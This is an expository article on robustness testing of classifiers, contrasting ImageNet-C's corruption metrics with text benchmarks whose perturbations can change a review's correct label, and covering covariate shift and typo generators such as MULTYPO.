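# Testing text classifiers with noise that can change meaning, and how this differs from corrupting images

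## What a robustness test measures, and how ImageNet-C does it

A robustness test measures how well a machine-learning model performs when its inputs differ from the clean examples developers usually judge it on. Most of the models tested are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of categories. An image classifier might label a photograph "tree frog" or "toucan", and a sentiment classifier labels a film review "positive" or "negative". Robustness tests for text borrow much of their design from tests for images, especially ImageNet-C, a 2019 collection of artificially damaged photographs. That design may not suit text, because changing one word of a review can change whether it recommends the film, while a blurred photograph of a frog still shows a frog.

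An ordinary test, without damaged inputs, uses a test set of inputs that the developers kept out of training, each with a label treated as the correct answer. An item might be a photograph labeled "tree frog" for an image classifier, or the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" labeled "positive" for a text classifier. Accuracy is the share of items on which the classifier's answer matches the label. If $f$ is the classifier, and pairs of input $x$ and label $y$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, accuracy is $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$.

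A robustness test adds a perturbation, which is any deliberate alteration of a test input, such as scattering coloured specks over the frog or typing "suberb" for "superb". Both of these are also corruptions, meaning that they imitate ordinary damage, such as that caused by a faulty sensor or a hasty typist, and that the tester picks them without reference to the model under test. An adversarial example is an altered input that someone finds by searching for a change that makes one particular model err.

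### Average accuracy, consistency and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They noted that adversarial examples had become such a popular subject that people often wrote "robustness" when they meant only adversarial robustness, and they distinguished three quantities.

Corruption robustness is average accuracy under corruption:

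$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

Testers compute it by drawing a corruption $c$ from a set $C$ with roughly its real-world frequency, applying it to the inputs, comparing the answers with the labels, and averaging over corruptions. The formula compares the answer to the altered input $c(x)$ with the label $y$ of the original input $x$, a detail that matters a great deal for text. A label that testers carry over like this, without checking it against the altered input, is an inherited label.

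Consistency is the probability that a small change leaves the classifier's answer as it was:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of slight alterations, such as moving the whole photograph one pixel to the left. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this quantity "perturbation robustness", using "perturbation" only for slight alterations. Consistency doesn't measure whether the answers are right, because the comparison no longer uses the label. For example, a sentiment classifier that returns "positive" for every review is perfectly consistent but gets every negative review wrong.

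Worst-case robustness is accuracy under the most harmful alteration that a search can find within some limit:

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta_b}\ \Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

The symbol $\delta$ stands for a pattern of small numbers that the attacker adds to the pixel values, and $\Delta_b$ is the set of all patterns faint enough to fit a budget $b$. The probability is again over pairs of input and label from $\mathcal{D}$. (Words have no faint version, so attacks on text usually search through word substitutions instead.) Read literally, the formula is kinder to the classifier than most attacks are. The minimum stands outside the probability, so one pattern $\delta$ has to serve for every photograph, whereas an attacker normally looks for a fresh pattern for each. The stricter quantity puts the minimum inside:

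$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta_b}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy can be much lower when an attacker chooses the noise for each input. Suppose a classifier gets 100 clean photographs right, and each of ten noise patterns fools it on a different ten. Average accuracy under noise, consistency, and accuracy under the worst single pattern are all 90%, but an attacker who can choose a pattern for each photograph reduces accuracy to zero. Which measure matters depends on the source of the damage. A spammer can choose words to fool a classifier, whereas ImageNet-C tests corruptions such as fog, which are not chosen to fool it.

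### Building ImageNet-C

The raw material is the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives the size of that set as 50,000 images. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that imitate 15 types of damage, in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise (as in poor light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (stray coloured pixels, as from bit errors).
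- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost on the lens, fog and changes of brightness.
- **Digital:** changes of contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 types comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions. Applying them to 50,000 photographs produces 750,000 corrupted images per severity level and 3.75 million in all. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within a severity level, so that the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next.

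Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions. People cope well with kinds of damage they have never seen, and the benchmark is meant to test whether a classifier does too. Training on the test's own fog and blur would make a model look more robust than it is. For tuning, they supply four further corruptions, one per group, separate from the main 15.

Each corrupted image in ImageNet-C keeps the label of the original photograph, so a picture of a tree frog is still labelled "tree frog" after fog is added. This seems safe for most of the images, and *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) classes most ImageNet robustness sets as covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur while the probability of each label given an input stays the same. Keeping the label is less safe at the highest severity levels,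 where the corruption often hides the object altogether, according to *SwordBench* (2026).

### Corruption error, with ResNet-50 as an example

For each corruption type $c$ and severity $s$, testers record the error rate $E_{s,c}^f$, the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong. They then add up the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012:

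$$\text{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

This is the corruption error. Its average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error (mCE), which papers print as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for how much the corruptions differ in difficulty. Averaged over severities, AlexNet errs on 56.5% of images under brightness changes and on 92.3% under impulse noise. An error rate of 50% would therefore be poor on brightness and, for 2019, remarkable on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich add that any baseline will do, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, in which case the corruption error is just the error rate. But the choice affects how much each corruption counts. Because AlexNet's error is lower on brightness, cutting a model's error by one percentage point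 there lowers the mCE about 1.6 times as much as on impulse noise.

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean photographs and an mCE of 76.7. Some of its results by type look like this, with ResNet-50's error rates worked back from the published ratios:

| Corruption | AlexNet's mean error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's mean error | ResNet-50's relative corruption error |
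|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | about 71% | 104 |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89 | about 74% | 126 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | about 32% | 62 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | about 47% | 132 |

For Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rate is 0.80 × 88.6%, or about 71%. The same multiplication over all 15 types gives an average error rate of roughly 61%, up from 24% on clean images. AlexNet's average is 79%. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is therefore not the percentage of damaged images it got wrong.

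The last column of the table uses a different formula. A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it is good at everything, clean photographs included. To isolate the decline, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error rate before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

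Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error from 23.9% to about 71%, an increase of 47 points, and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 88.6%, an increase of 45 points. The ratio of these increases is 1.04, which the table lists as 104. The average over all corruption types is 105.0, so by this measure ResNet-50 was slightly less robust than AlexNet, a network from 2012. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that mCE fell from AlexNet to ResNet mostly because accuracy improved in general, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

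That conclusion calls for some caution. AlexNet was already wrong on 43.5% of clean images, and at 88.6% error its accuracy could not fall much further, which makes it look better in any comparison of declines. In the same paper, ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, broke the pattern. It both scored better and declined less, with an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

### ImageNet-P and flipped answers

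For consistency, Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion set, ImageNet-P. It turns each validation photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of slight change. In one sequence the picture slides sideways a pixel at a time; in others it tilts, brightens or grows. The score is the flip probability, the share of neighbouring frames between which the classifier's top answer changes. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each there are $m(n-1)$ neighbouring pairs, so if $x_{i,j}$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$,

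$$\text{flip probability}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } f(x_{i,j})\neq f(x_{i,j-1})}{m(n-1)}$$

For noise, the comparison is always with the clean first frame, because noisy frames do not follow from one another. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, and averaging that over the ten changes gives its mean flip rate.

ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changed its prediction between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time as the picture slowly changed scale. AlexNet changed its prediction 23.5% of the time. ResNet-18's flip rate for scale is its percentage divided by AlexNet's, times 100, which is 66. ResNet-50's mean flip rate over all ten types of change was 58.0.

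The two benchmarks can rank models in opposite orders. ResNet-18 did better than the older VGG-19 on ImageNet-C (an mCE of 84.7 against 88.9) but worse on ImageNet-P (a mean flip rate of 72.8 against 66.9). When a paper reports "robustness", readers therefore need to know which quantity it measured.

### Where ImageNet-C scores stand now

Later models have much lower mCEs than ResNet-50's 76.7. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reported 45.45 for a large vision transformer, a newer type of network. *DINOv2* (2023) reported 31.5 for one of its models, and *DINOv3* (2025) reported 19.6 for its largest, compared with 30.0 for a strong competitor, SigLIP 2. The comparison with 2019 is loose because the DINOv3 figure comes from a simple linear classifier on top of the large model's fixed internal features, with higher-resolution images, and the large model had learned from far more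 than ImageNet.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, think ImageNet-C no longer serves its original purpose because of that extra training data. Blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web, so a model trained on web images has already seen most of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Its good score may therefore reflect familiarity, rather than the generalisation that a good score from ResNet-50 would have shown. They found that modern models score similarly on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but differ widely on six new, deliberately artificial distortions. Familiarity can't fully explain the models' performance, though, because the best of them matched or beat the best human observers on the new distortions, which the models had probably never seen.

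Researchers still use ImageNet-C. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a best accuracy of 53.0% at severity 5, even though its method adapts the model to the corrupted images during the test. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that glass blur reduces the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model, which is trained on images and their captions, by 9.4%. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests on ImageNet-C and two successors with 10 and 12 further corruptions, and *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts the design to models that take both images and text as input.

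mCE scores from different papers can be compared only if they were normalised in the same way. *ODF-Net* (2026), which uses smaller datasets related to ImageNet-C, defines "mCE" as 100 minus average accuracy, without dividing by AlexNet's errors, and warns that its values are not comparable with the normalised ones. Under this definition, ResNet-50's normalised score of 76.7 would be about 61.

### What text benchmarks took over

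Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020) tested text classifiers in a similar way in *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, and call the work of Hendrycks and Dietterich "a major inspiration". They started from four existing test sets, including two collections of film reviews. SST2 contains single sentences of about 18 words, and IMDB contains reviews of about 233 words. A program then damaged one, three, five or eight words in each text, which roughly corresponds to the severity levels in ImageNet-C. It made spelling errors, added noise such as stray symbols and emojis, or swapped words for synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of word relations. The damaged text kept the label of the original.

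Desai and colleagues report the drop in accuracy and, unlike ImageNet-C, don't divide a classifier's errors by a baseline's. On clean SST2 reviews their two classifiers, FastText and a bidirectional LSTM (both modest by present standards), scored 86.7% and 89.5%. With eight words damaged, accuracy fell by up to 11.1% for FastText and up to 37.9% for the LSTM. In half of their test sets, the program damaged the words that mattered most to the model's own prediction, as estimated by an explanation tool, LIME. ImageNet-C has no equivalent. Because these alterations depend on the model under test, they are not corruptions in the sense above and are closer to an adversarial search.

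Rychalska, Basaj and two colleagues released WildNLP, a framework that adds keyboard errors and misspellings to text, in *Models in the Wild* (2019). Moradi and Samwald tried a wider range of automatic changes to characters and words in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021). In their tests, BERT, then a leading language model, scored 92.2% on clean film reviews, 77.1% after random character insertions and 67.5% after synonym replacement.

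Desai and colleagues thus adopted automatic alteration, inherited labels, and a drop in accuracy as the headline result. Automation saves labor only if nobody has to relabel the output, and a drop in accuracy is evidence against the model only if the inherited labels are still right. The method therefore assumes that the alterations are label-preserving, meaning that the task's correct label is the same after the change as before it.

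Desai and colleagues state the assumption openly for synonyms, which they describe as "almost guaranteed to preserve most of the document's overall meaning" and therefore the label. But they also observe that changing a single word can alter a text's class, while a single pixel rarely matters much to an image. Moradi and Samwald are more cautious. They expect character changes to usually preserve meaning, but want testers to monitor word changes and discard or relabel any text that no longer fits its original label. Without that check, a program could change "the acting is superb" to "the acting is tolerable", and a classifier that then answered "negative" would be marked wrong even if a human reader agreed with it.

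## When the correct label survives the noise: covariate shift in images and text

Testing a classifier on altered inputs with their original labels is fair only if the alterations never change the correct answer. This condition is usually formalized as covariate shift.

"Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits the idea to Shimodaira, whose paper of 2000, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, had in mind problems such as sample surveys, where the people who answer differ from the population at large. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example closer to the present subject. A classifier learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs, and then has to do it on cartoons. The cartoons look quite different, but a cartoon cat is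 still a cat, so any drop in accuracy is the classifier's fault. With $P$ for the original distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$, and $Q$ for the new one, covariate shift means

$$Q(x)\neq P(x)\quad\text{but}\quad Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x).$$

### What inherited labels do to the distribution

Let $T(x'\mid x)$ be the probability that a perturbation turns the text $x$ into $x'$. For random typing errors, $T$ spreads over many misspellings of $x$. The tester draws a labelled text from $P$, alters the text and copies the label, which gives the benchmark the distribution

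$$Q(x',y)=\sum_x P(x,y)\,T(x'\mid x).$$

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) also keeps the label fixed by definition. It allows an example $(x,y)$ to be changed to any pair $(\tilde x,y)$ in which each word of $\tilde x$ comes from a list of similar words. The lists are meant to contain substitutes that will probably preserve the label, but the notation cannot represent a case where they don't.

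Dividing $Q(x',y)$ by the total probability of $x'$ shows what an inherited label measures:

$$Q(y\mid x')=\sum_x P(y\mid x)\,w(x\mid x'),\qquad w(x\mid x')=\frac{P(x)\,T(x'\mid x)}{\sum_{z}P(z)\,T(x'\mid z)}.$$

The weight $w(x\mid x')$ is the probability that $x'$ started out as $x$. So $Q(y\mid x')$ is a weighted average of the label probabilities of the texts that $x'$ might have come from. Covariate shift requires this average to equal $P(y\mid x')$, the probability of label $y$ for the altered text taken on its own. That is guaranteed if $T$ only ever moves between texts with the same label probabilities, since every term in the average then equals $P(y\mid x')$. (It could also happen by luck, if errors from different originals cancel.)

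According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label. A sentiment label fits this description if an annotator chose it after reading the review. But if the review is then altered and keeps its original label, the altered text had no influence on that label.

If $P$ gives $x'$ no probability, then $P(y\mid x')$ can take any value without contradicting the data, a problem that Chen and Xia (2025) treat at length in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*. This happens with a misspelling that no original review contains, and probably with a photograph under heavy artificial noise. The correct label then has to come from outside the original distribution. Human judgement is the obvious source, so $P(y\mid x')$ will here mean the share of competent readers who would give $x'$ the label $y$.

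Chen and Xia propose a different repair. They match each input from one distribution with a nearby input from the other and compare the pair's label probabilities. That works for their purpose of bounding a model's error on new data, but it wouldn't catch an inherited label that the noise has made wrong. If an altered review is matched with its own original, the two labels agree automatically because one is a copy of the other, so somebody still has to read the altered review to check its label.

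### "Good" becomes "goood", "fine", "god" or "bad"

Suppose that 98 of 100 readers call the sentence "The acting is good" positive, and that a program replaces "good" with one of four other words, chosen with equal probability. The percentages of readers in this table are invented, but the pattern should be familiar to anyone who has read the output of such programs.

| Altered sentence | Readers who would say "positive" | Inherited labels that are "positive" | What happened to the label |
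|---|---|---|---|
| The acting is goood | 98% | 98% | kept |
| The acting is fine | 80% | 98% | kept, with less strength |
| The acting is god | 60% | 98% | left unclear |
| The acting is bad | 2% | 98% | reversed |

Only "goood" satisfies covariate shift exactly. "Fine" violates it on a strict reading, although the violation would not show up in a benchmark that stores one majority label per text. "God" is ambiguous because it could be a typo for "good" or the start of "god-awful". The label that "bad" inherits from the original text is clearly wrong.

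Suppose one classifier labels the first three sentences "positive" and the last "negative", as most readers would, while a second ignores the final word and always outputs "positive". Scored against the inherited labels, the first classifier gets (98 + 98 + 98 + 2)/4 = 74% and the second gets 98%. Scored against the readers' labels, the first gets (98 + 80 + 60 + 98)/4 = 84% and the second gets 60%, so the inherited labels rank the worse classifier higher.

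Things get stranger if "The acting is bad" also occurs in the original test set. Say it's as common there as "The acting is good", and the program leaves it alone half the time. Of the copies of "The acting is bad" in the finished benchmark, a third then come from the positive sentence and two thirds are genuine. The formula gives

$$Q(\text{positive}\mid\text{“The acting is bad”})=\tfrac13(0.98)+\tfrac23(0.02)=0.34.$$

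The benchmark now contains identical sentences with opposite labels, and no classifier can score better than 66% on them.

*Subtract the Corruption* (2025), which is about repairing models trained on corrupted data, describes a corruption as a rule $\kappa(x',y'\mid x,y)$ that may change the input, the label or both. In its label-noise cases, the input stays the same and a wrong label replaces the right one. A text benchmark can create the same mismatch by keeping the label and changing the text until the label is wrong.

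### Relabelling the reversed review

There is nothing wrong with "The acting is bad" as a test sentence. It is ordinary English with an obvious correct label, and it is probably more common in film reviews than "The acting is goood". If somebody labels the altered texts afresh, the benchmark has the distribution

$$R(x',y)=Q(x')\,P(y\mid x'),$$

and $R(y\mid x')=P(y\mid x')$ by construction, whatever the perturbation was. Relabelling therefore restores covariate shift even when every edit reverses the meaning. The choice of perturbation decides which texts appear in the test, and the choice of labels decides whether the test is fair.

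Sometimes a program can relabel the text it changes. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) separates transformations that preserve the label from "sibylvariant" ones, which change it in a way the tester can know beforehand. For example, a program can replace a verb with its opposite, turning "I love pizza" into "I hate pizza", and switch the sentiment label at the same time. But a program can also reverse the meaning unintentionally and leave the old label in place. In an example from *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, an automatic attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". This changed the correct label from negative to positive, so a classifier that correctly changed its prediction would appear to have been fooled.

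*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats adversarial examples, changes of subject area and tests that remove misleading patterns from the data all as covariate shift. The last group includes film reviews that people rewrote to carry the opposite label. The survey also warns that some ways of generating data may break covariate shift, because automatic attacks can produce texts whose labels don't match what people perceive. Both statements are right, because the people who rewrote the reviews also updated the labels, whereas the attacks kept the original labels even when the meaning had changed.

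The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Li and colleagues name a second condition, that the overall share of each label, $P(y)$, should stay fixed. Inherited labels always meet this condition, even when they are wrong, because the tester copies every label unchanged. Correct relabelling can violate it. If every positive review becomes negative, for example, the share of positives falls to zero. The more common definition, which Djolonga and colleagues use for images, has no such condition. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) even studies how to estimate label shares that have changed under covariate shift.

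Keeping some inherited labels is defensible even where readers are unsure. *General Supervision via Probabilistic Transformations* (2019) lists inputs that noise has corrupted at test time as a separate case from covariate shift. On that view, the classifier should infer the original's label from a damaged copy, and $Q(y\mid x')$ is exactly the right target. If a reviewer meant "good" and dropped a letter, "positive" is the correct label for "The acting is god". This argument holds only if $T$ produces slips that people really make, at about the rate they make them. Hardly anyone types "bad" when they mean "good", so the argument can't justify the last row of the table.

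### Why pixels differ from words

The contrast Desai and colleagues drew between words and pixels is common. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) draws it for attacks on classifiers, and *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) draws it for data augmentation, in which developers alter training examples to get more of them. The 2023 paper also reports that randomly swapping or deleting words, which gives no guarantee of keeping the label correct, improved models more than synonym replacement, which tends to keep it correct. Training can evidently still improve a model when some labels are wrong, but every wrong label in a test directly affects the score.

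Noise is less likely to change the correct label of an image than of a short text, partly because images are more redundant. An ImageNet-C image is 224 pixels square, or 50,176 pixels in total, while an SST2 review has about 18 words, so replacing one word is proportionally like replacing about 2,800 pixels. If coloured specks were scattered over 2,800 pixels of a tree frog, the pixels next to them would still show the frog. In "The acting is good", only "good" expresses the verdict. The contrast is weaker for longer texts. A 233-word IMDB review usually expresses its verdict several times, so reversing one adjective will rarely overturn it.

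Images can also be corrupted gradually. A program can brighten a pixel by one step out of 255 or blur a picture slightly more, so severity 2 lies between severities 1 and 3. Text benchmarks count altered words instead, but one substitution can change the correct label when eight misspellings don't. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different images can look identical to a person, but two different texts never do. According to Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, attackers generally try to preserve a text's meaning because they can't make their changes invisible.

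Wang and colleagues add another difference between images and text, which seems less convincing. They argue that training and test images mostly share the same "support" (the set of inputs with some chance of occurring) because pixel values always run from 0 to 255, whereas two bodies of text can have different vocabularies. Single pixels do share a support, but so do single letters, which also come from a fixed set. A whole photograph under heavy noise may be as unlike a collection of clean photographs as "goood" is unlike edited prose.

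The most important difference between corrupting images and corrupting text is probably how the damage changes the evidence for the label. Blur averages neighbouring pixels and removes detail, so a frog looks more like a green smear but hardly ever more like a toucan. Substituting a word replaces one piece of evidence with another, which may strongly support the other label. The effect depends at least as much on the kind of damage as on the medium. Deleting both o's from "good", for example, removes detail much as blur does. Adding fog to a clear image doesn't change the correct label when the task is to name an animal, but it does when the task is to tell clear weather from foggy.

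### Where people stop recognising the picture

Enough blur makes any photograph unrecognizable, so a corrupted image can't safely inherit the original's label at every severity. Labels can be doubtful even without added corruption. Djolonga and colleagues suggest that ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes, goes beyond covariate shift because the label is hard to define given the image.

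Tasche's analysis explains why losing information can break covariate shift. Suppose that blur turns orange cats and foxes into the same orange smudge. A smudge is a cat 90% of the time in a collection with nine cats for every fox, but only 50% of the time in a collection with equal numbers, so covariate shift fails for the smudges. It holds for the sharp pictures because each one has the same label in both collections. Tasche proves that covariate shift is guaranteed to hold after information is removed only if what remains includes everything in the original input that is relevant to the label.

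In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured where that point lies for real corruptions, using about 2,000 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a mask of visual noise, and answered "car" or "not car". The study covered eight kinds of damage, with 1,000 pairs of original and damaged pictures for each. Five people judged every picture, which produced 80,000 answers, half of them for originals.

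The settings of a corruption program don't reliably show how bad the result looks, since brightening can improve a dark picture and ruin a bright one. So Hu and colleagues used an existing measure of image quality to score every damaged picture on a common scale of visual change, from 0 for no visible loss to 1 for the loss of all visual information. For each kind of damage, they then looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They repeated part of the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures.

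| Damage | Limit on ImageNet pictures | Limit on CIFAR-10 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Shifted red, green and blue values | 0.82 | not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | not tested |

People can evidently still recognize heavily corrupted images, at least when the originals were sharp. ImageNet-C goes beyond what people can tolerate for brightness, but its range for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost is narrower than what they can tolerate.

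This is compatible with the finding in *SwordBench* that the highest severities often hide the object altogether, because spotting a car is far easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, many of them closely related animals. A picture much too blurred to identify a species of frog can still be clear enough to rule out a car. The limits in the table are therefore probably generous for ImageNet's own labels. The time limit has the opposite effect, because people might recognise more if they had longer than a fifth of a second.

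Hu and colleagues require that a model's accuracy should not fall as long as the damage stays within the limits people tolerate. None of the 13 models they tested met this requirement with 95% confidence, although some came close. ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 99.5% to 99.1% under Gaussian noise.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger version, with 7,718 participants, 14 corruptions and 16 categories to choose from. Participants gave about 70,000 answers on damaged pictures and 50,000 on originals. For every corruption, human accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster past a turning point. The curves were nearly the same across types of noise, and also across types of blur.

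Shen and colleagues also checked how much of the scale of visual change ImageNet-C covers. Coverage ranged from 33% for motion blur and glass blur to 59% for brightness. For Gaussian noise it was 44%, with almost nothing below 0.5 on the scale, so an average over ImageNet-C's noisy pictures barely measures performance under mild noise. Two models with nearly equal accuracy on those pictures differed when tested across the whole scale.

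No model matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur. But under Gaussian noise, the three best models beat people once the visual change passed 0.85. The noisy pictures must still have contained information about the object that people couldn't use in a fifth of a second. So the label may remain correct well beyond the human limit, which marks the point where people can no longer confirm it.

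Benchmark builders can manage this problem in images because failure comes gradually along a measurable scale, so a cut-off below the turning point removes most of the doubtful pictures. No such cut-off exists for text, because a reversed review such as "The acting is bad" remains perfectly legible. As a picture degrades, people's agreement with the inherited label should fall towards chance, which is 50% with two categories and about 6% with 16. With a reversed review, agreement falls far below chance, to 2% in the example above. An experiment that measures agreement can therefore help distinguish perturbations that destroyed information, which is suggested by agreement near chance, from those that changed the answer, which is suggested by agreement well below it.

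### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

Many builders of text benchmarks try to keep the label correct by preserving the text's meaning. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if readers agree that the text still means the same thing. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from label preservation because it compares the original and perturbed texts rather than their labels. A perturbation can change either the meaning or the label without changing the other.

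| | Label kept | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning kept** | "What is the matter?" becomes "What's the matter?" (sentiment) | "Why" becomes "wherefore" (dating English) |
| **Meaning changed** | One director's name replaces another's in a favourable review (sentiment) | "Amateurish" becomes "enthusiastic" (sentiment) |

Changing the director's name makes the review praise a different person, but the review is as positive as before. Wang and colleagues cite a similar case from question answering, where the tester adds a distracting sentence to a passage. The sentence adds information but doesn't change the answer to the question.

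Morris and colleagues give an example of the opposite case. They expect the correct output to stay the same as long as the meaning does, but imagine a task in which a classifier must tell Modern English from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with its old synonym "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Tasks like this are less common than sentiment analysis, but substituting synonyms carries the same risk in any task about style, period, dialect or reading level.

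Whether a perturbation preserves the label depends on the task. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* gives the example of random word insertion, which generally doesn't change a text's topic but does change the label if the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

For a classification benchmark, testers need to check that the label is still correct. Checking the meaning instead would throw out usable items, such as the review with the new director, and in a task about style it would keep items whose labels are now wrong. The choice also affects the figures that papers report. *TCAB* asked people only whether the label had survived, and notes that studies that check whether the whole meaning survived often report significantly lower rates. A tester who reuses altered texts for a second task has to check the labels again, because edits that preserve a text's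 sentiment may change its style.

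## Choosing noise that keeps the meaning: typing errors and real edits

Typing errors such as "goood" are the closest equivalent in text to blurring an image, and people do make them. A program can generate millions of them, but without rules about which letters it can change, it will sometimes turn one word into another, and the label carried over from the original text may then be wrong.

### How a program makes a typing error

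*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MULTYPO, a program that imitates typing errors on the physical keyboards of 12 languages. It can replace a letter with its left or right neighbour on the keyboard, add an extra letter, drop a letter, or swap two consecutive letters. It swaps only letters that a touch typist would type with different hands, because swaps often happen when the two hands are out of sync.

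Suppose the error generator is given "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" and an error rate of 10%. It multiplies the rate by the nine words and rounds to one error. It then picks a word with probability proportional to the square root of its length, since people make more typing errors in long words. "Superb" has about a 14% chance of being picked, and each "is" about 8%. Next it picks a letter, never the first in the word, and with later letters more likely than earlier ones. In "superb", the final "b" is twice as likely as the "u". Last, it picks the operation, with a 15.25% chance of adding a letter and a 28.25% chance for each of the other three operations. The review might now end in "superv" or "suprb". At a rate of 40% the sentence would get four errors, and at 70% six.

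To test whether MULTYPO's errors look human, Zhao and colleagues showed at least 15 people per language 30 sentences with errors added, half by MULTYPO and half by a simpler program that ignores keyboard layout. On average, the English readers judged 10.0 of the 15 MULTYPO sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. MULTYPO did significantly better in every language except Arabic. The readers were not asked whether the text still had the same answer.

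Earlier studies already used these operations. In 2020, Desai and colleagues dropped, swapped and repeated letters and simulated hits on neighbouring keys, much as WildNLP had done a year earlier. They also swapped words that sound alike, such as "brake" and "break". Moradi and Samwald added misspellings from a Wikipedia list and random changes of letter case.

### Error rate as severity

Researchers who use the number of errors as a severity level count errors in different units. Desai and colleagues damage a fixed number of words in each text, which is a much larger share of a short text than of a long one. In a side experiment, they deleted eight random words from each review. Their LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.2% on the single-sentence SST2 reviews, where eight words are almost half the text, but only from 90.1% to 88.0% on the long IMDB reviews.

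Moradi and Samwald set a maximum of one to four edits per text. Averaged over their character-level methods, BERT lost 17.4 points on film reviews at the first level and 21.3 at the fourth, so the first edit did most of the damage. Some texts may have received fewer edits than the maximum, which would make the later edits look less harmful. Zhao and colleagues account for text length by tying the number of errors to the number of words. Their readers found the sentences less natural as the rate rose. The upper levels are useful for drawing a curve, but they no longer imitate ordinary typing, since few people make seven errors in ten words.

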